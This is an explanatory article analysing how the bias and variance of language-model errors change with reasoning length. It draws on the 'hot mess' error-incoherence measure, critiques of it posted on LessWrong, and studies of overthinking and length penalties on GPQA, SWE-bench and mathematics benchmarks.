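Each SWE-bench task comes with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works. If a model's code passes a given test with probability $p$, then the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence for that test is, oddly, just the pass rate $p$. A test that the model passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9, and one that it never passes scores 0. For a group of tests, the measure shows whether failures come from tests the model always fails or from tests it sometimes passes.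 Two tests that are each passed half the time give 0.5, while one test always passed and one always failed give 0, although the average pass rate is the same. The rise in error-incoherence with longer sequences of actions means that more of the failures came from tests the model sometimes passes.

### Longer and shorter answers to the same question

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, so both halves contained the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

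In the Brier formula, when each answer is a single choice, equal accuracy means equal total error, so any increase in variance is matched by an equal decrease in bias. The longer answers were wrong about as often, but their mistakes were spread over more options. This moves them from the first row of the table towards the second, which is not obviously worse.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, offers an explanation that has little to do with the models. On many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be made for more of them. Anyone who reasoned at length would then give more varied answers. If that is right, long reasoning is still linked to variance, but the link reflects the questions rather than how models fail.

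The model also determined the length itself, so bad starts could explain the split as well, by causing both the length and the scatter.

Hägele and colleagues' comparison of reasoning budgets supports this second reading. The experimenters set the amount of reasoning, from low to high effort for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused error-incoherence, larger budgets should have raised it. The effect of budgets was also much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short answers, as one would expect if a naturally long answer is mainly a sign that the attempt is going badly.

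One suggested reason larger budgets help is that the model has more room to backtrack and correct itself. To test this, researchers counted how often the word "Wait" occurred in Qwen3's traces relative to their length. Its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU the traces where it was more frequent had higher error-incoherence. The count is a crude measure of self-correction, but these results don't support the explanation.

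### Averaging as a test

Averaging repeated answers separates bias from variance because it reduces only the variance. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each with a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. In groups of $E$ answers, variance fell as $1/E$ and bias stayed the same, as the algebra for independent samples requires. The size of the remaining bias is the useful result, because resampling can't remove it.

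For the second row of the table, averaging nine answers would reduce the Brier error from 1.80 to 1.16, and averaging more could not reduce it below 1.08. The averaged answer is less confidently wrong, but a vote among the answers would still pick a wrong one. Averaging therefore shows how much of the error is scatter, but a vote is needed to show whether the answers are scattered around the right one.

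Neither is much use for an agent whose actions can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues point out that a system acting in the world usually can't return to its starting point and try again.

### What critics said about the measure

The paper first used the plain word "incoherence", and much of the criticism concerned that word. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it is rarely wrong. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. He also argues that the paper overstated its mixed results on model size.

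Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model and replied that the measure describes only the makeup of the errors, not their number. He called the measure's relationship with model size complex, but its relationship with task length "extremely robust". In another reply, the research team conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

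A commenter on RobertM's post considered even the result on length trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes but there is no reason for consistent errors to become more common, so variance must make up a larger share of the error. But bias did rise with length on GPQA. A hard question can lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, so it wasn't clear in advance whether bias or variance would grow faster.

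A single number can also reflect several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), another LessWrong post, suggests that the main cause in long traces is that the model loses track of early information, and proposes repeating that information just before the model decides.

Length has the clearest effect in an experiment that uses yet another kind of average. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple surface. Error-incoherence rose with every step, and increasing model size reduced bias much more than variance. These models always chose their most probable next token, so repeated runs from the same point would have been identical, and the variance was instead across 4,096 starting points. The results show that small errors add up over a long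 sequence, but not that a model's answers to one question vary more.

### When scatter helps and when it hurts

More variance can lower or raise accuracy, depending on whether the model's most common answer is right. If it is right, every other answer is a mistake, so more variance means fewer right answers. If it is wrong, any other answer might be right, so more variance can raise accuracy. For example, a model that always chooses the same wrong option has an accuracy of 0%, but if 40% of its answers move to the right option, its accuracy rises to 40%.

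For the plain error rate, Hägele and colleagues multiply variance by +1 on questions where the most common answer is right and by −1 where it is wrong, because giving a different answer can then reduce the error. This is exact with two options. With more, a different answer helps only if it is the right one. Because the sign changes, they don't compute error-incoherence from the error rate.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, build an explanation of overthinking on this effect. They treat a model's answers as a bell curve with variance $s^2$, whose center lies at a distance $d$ from the correct answer. The reward for an answer is also a bell curve, centered on the correct answer with variance $w^2$. The expected reward is

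$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(w^2+s^2)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(w^2+s^2)}\right).$$

If $d$ is no larger than $w$, any scatter lowers the reward. If $d$ is larger, the reward is highest at $s^2 = d^2 - w^2$. With $w = 1$, the values are:

| Variance of the answers | Center on the right answer ($d=0$) | Center 3 units away ($d=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.065 |
| 8 | 0.133 | 0.081 |
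| 24 | 0.080 | 0.067 |
| 99 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

In the last column, the answers all miss the target at first, then cover it, and finally spread so widely that few land near it. Ghosal and colleagues propose that longer thinking mainly increases the spread of the answers. If so, accuracy would rise and then fall without any change in the quality of the reasoning, and they call the early gains an illusion.

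### Forcing a model to go on

To test this, they used three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The software again added "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped reasoning. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy followed the same rise and fall for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

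They measured scatter as entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain of its answer and grows as the probability spreads out.

| Test | Average thinking tokens | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,657 | 0.02 | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,983 | 0.12 | about 84.7% |
| MATH-500 | 16,109 | 3.0 | 78.3% |

On GSM8K the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

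The entropy in the last row of the table is hard to explain if it measures only the final answers. When 78.3% of answers are right, an average entropy of 3.0 would require more than a thousand different wrong answers per question, even if the unit is bits, which would require the fewest. The figure probably includes differences in how the model words its closing response, so it exaggerates how much the answers themselves varied.

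Ghosal and colleagues measured scatter in an unusual way, by sampling several final answers after the same finished trace, whereas Hägele and colleagues sampled a new trace each time. An ordinary trace almost fixes the answer, which is why the entropy starts at 0.02. A large rise suggests that a trace interrupted by many "Waits" no longer leads to a settled answer. That is a real failure, but the result may not apply to models that reason at length without being made to.

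The claim that the early gains are an illusion is also doubtful. The model already solved more than 80% of these problems, so the center of its answers was probably right for most of them, and extra scatter there lowers accuracy. For scatter to explain the gain, it would have to help on the few remaining problems by more than it hurts on the others. A simpler explanation is that the first extra "Wait" led the model to find some of its mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues hold the center fixed in their bell-curve model and don't measure whether it moved.

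Their comparison of one long trace with many short ones is more convincing. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 16,000 thinking tokens per GSM8K problem on a single trace, its accuracy fell about 12 points compared with ordinary thinking. When the same number of tokens was divided among independent traces, enough for about 40 of ordinary length, and the answer was chosen by majority vote, accuracy rose by about 10 points. This means that many of the model's ordinary mistakes on these problems were scattered. The experiment doesn't include a vote among the long traces, which would have shown whether their mistakes were scattered too.

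### A better center and more scatter

Nohara and colleagues did measure the center, in an ICML 2026 study. They trained models with penalties of different strengths for long responses, so that the models differ mainly in how much they write. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, training all three on mathematics and, in a separate run, the DeepSeek model on programming. They tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks, with 64 answers per problem on the smaller mathematics sets and 16 on the others.

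The paper compares sample accuracy, which is how often a single answer is right, with mode accuracy, which is how often the most common of the sampled answers is right. Mode accuracy is therefore the accuracy of a majority vote. Two programs count as the same answer if they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs, even if their text differs.

The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

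| | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose most common answer is right | 60 | 70 |
| Right answers on those questions | 90% | 76% |
| Right answers on the other questions | 10% | 10% |
| Mode accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Sample accuracy | 58% | 56.2% |

The most common answer from the model with longer reasoning is correct on ten more questions, but the model gives other answers more often. Its accuracy is slightly lower when it answers each question once, but much higher when the most common of several answers is used.

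Nohara and colleagues found that in most settings, sample accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell, while mode accuracy kept rising. They also measured mode leakage, which is how often an answer differs from the most common one, averaged over all problems. In the range of long responses, mode leakage rose with length, so individual answers differed from the most common answer more often even as that answer became more accurate.

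Mode leakage is also the top half of the log-loss formula for error-incoherence, so the two studies fit together:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\text{mode leakage}}{1 - \text{sample accuracy}}.$$

If mode leakage rises while sample accuracy stays level, error-incoherence also rises. Nohara and colleagues' results therefore imply the same rise that Hägele and colleagues observed, but also show that the center of the repeated answers was improving at the same time.

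The two exceptions were both on AIME 2025, where sample accuracy rose over the whole range of lengths, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Mode accuracy rose too. AIME 2025 was the hardest of the mathematics tests, so the best length may be longer than any response these models wrote.

Nohara and colleagues found that models with strong penalties still did worse when every model had the same 576 hours of computing time, even though the models with short responses completed more steps in that time. This ruled out one explanation for the poor results at short lengths, which was that these models learned less from the same number of steps because they wrote less during training.

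The check at the long end is less conclusive. Responses were limited to 32,000 tokens, and those that reached the limit had no final answer. When Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit for the DeepSeek model, accuracy still peaked at an intermediate length, and they conclude that cut-off responses are not the main cause of the decline. But the share of cut-off responses hardly changed, because most of those that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000. Some of these may have been repeating themselves and would never have ended. If so, part of the leakage comes from responses with no answer rather than a different one. A table of how many long responses ended without an answer would settle this.

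Each point on their curves is also a separately trained model, apparently from a single training run. A weaker penalty changes what a model learns as well as how much it writes. The results show that models trained to write more give answers that are better centered but more scattered, not that a given model's answers would scatter more if it wrote more.

### Does variance rise as bias falls?

In the classical pattern, bias falls and variance rises as a predictor becomes more flexible. The table shows how both change as reasoning gets longer. Only Hägele and colleagues computed bias, and some entries are derived from other measurements.

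| Comparison | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with longer average reasoning (Hägele and colleagues) | Rises | Rises faster |
| Longer answers to the same question (Hägele and colleagues) | Probably falls | Rises |
| Larger reasoning budget, except for Sonnet 4 (Hägele and colleagues) | Falls or stays about level | Falls |
| Added "Waits" (Ghosal and colleagues) | Not measured | Rises |
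| From short to medium responses (Nohara and colleagues) | Probably falls | Falls in most of the main settings |
| From medium to long responses (Nohara and colleagues) | Probably falls | Rises |

The second and last rows show the classical pattern. The last row is better evidence because mode accuracy and mode leakage both rose while sample accuracy stopped improving, and this happened with several penalties and on both mathematics and programming. That row also covers the range that researchers describe as overthinking.

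The pattern does not hold for the shortest responses. An underfitted predictor has low variance. A straight line through the London temperatures, for example, hardly changes from one sample of days to another. But in three of the four settings that Nohara and colleagues present in most detail, the answers of the models with the shortest responses varied more than those of models with medium ones. Their most common answers were also wrong more often. A model that stops too early seems to guess, and its guesses differ from one run to the next. Only Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 follows the classical pattern throughout, with leakage that rises steadily from the shortest responses to the longest.

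The budget results also conflict with the pattern. Larger budgets made o3-mini and o4-mini more accurate and their errors slightly less scattered, so variance must have fallen. These budgets may have stayed below the length at which errors become more scattered. The models may also have learned in training to use the extra budget to check their work, which would remove random slips much as averaging does.

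Even the rows that fit describe variance between answers from one model. Overfitting in the classical sense would appear as variance between models trained on different data, which none of these experiments measures. Researchers could extend Nohara and colleagues' set-up to measure it by training several models at each penalty, each on a different selection of problems, and comparing how far the models' most common answers differ. If those differences grew with response length, longer reasoning would go with higher variance in the classical sense too.
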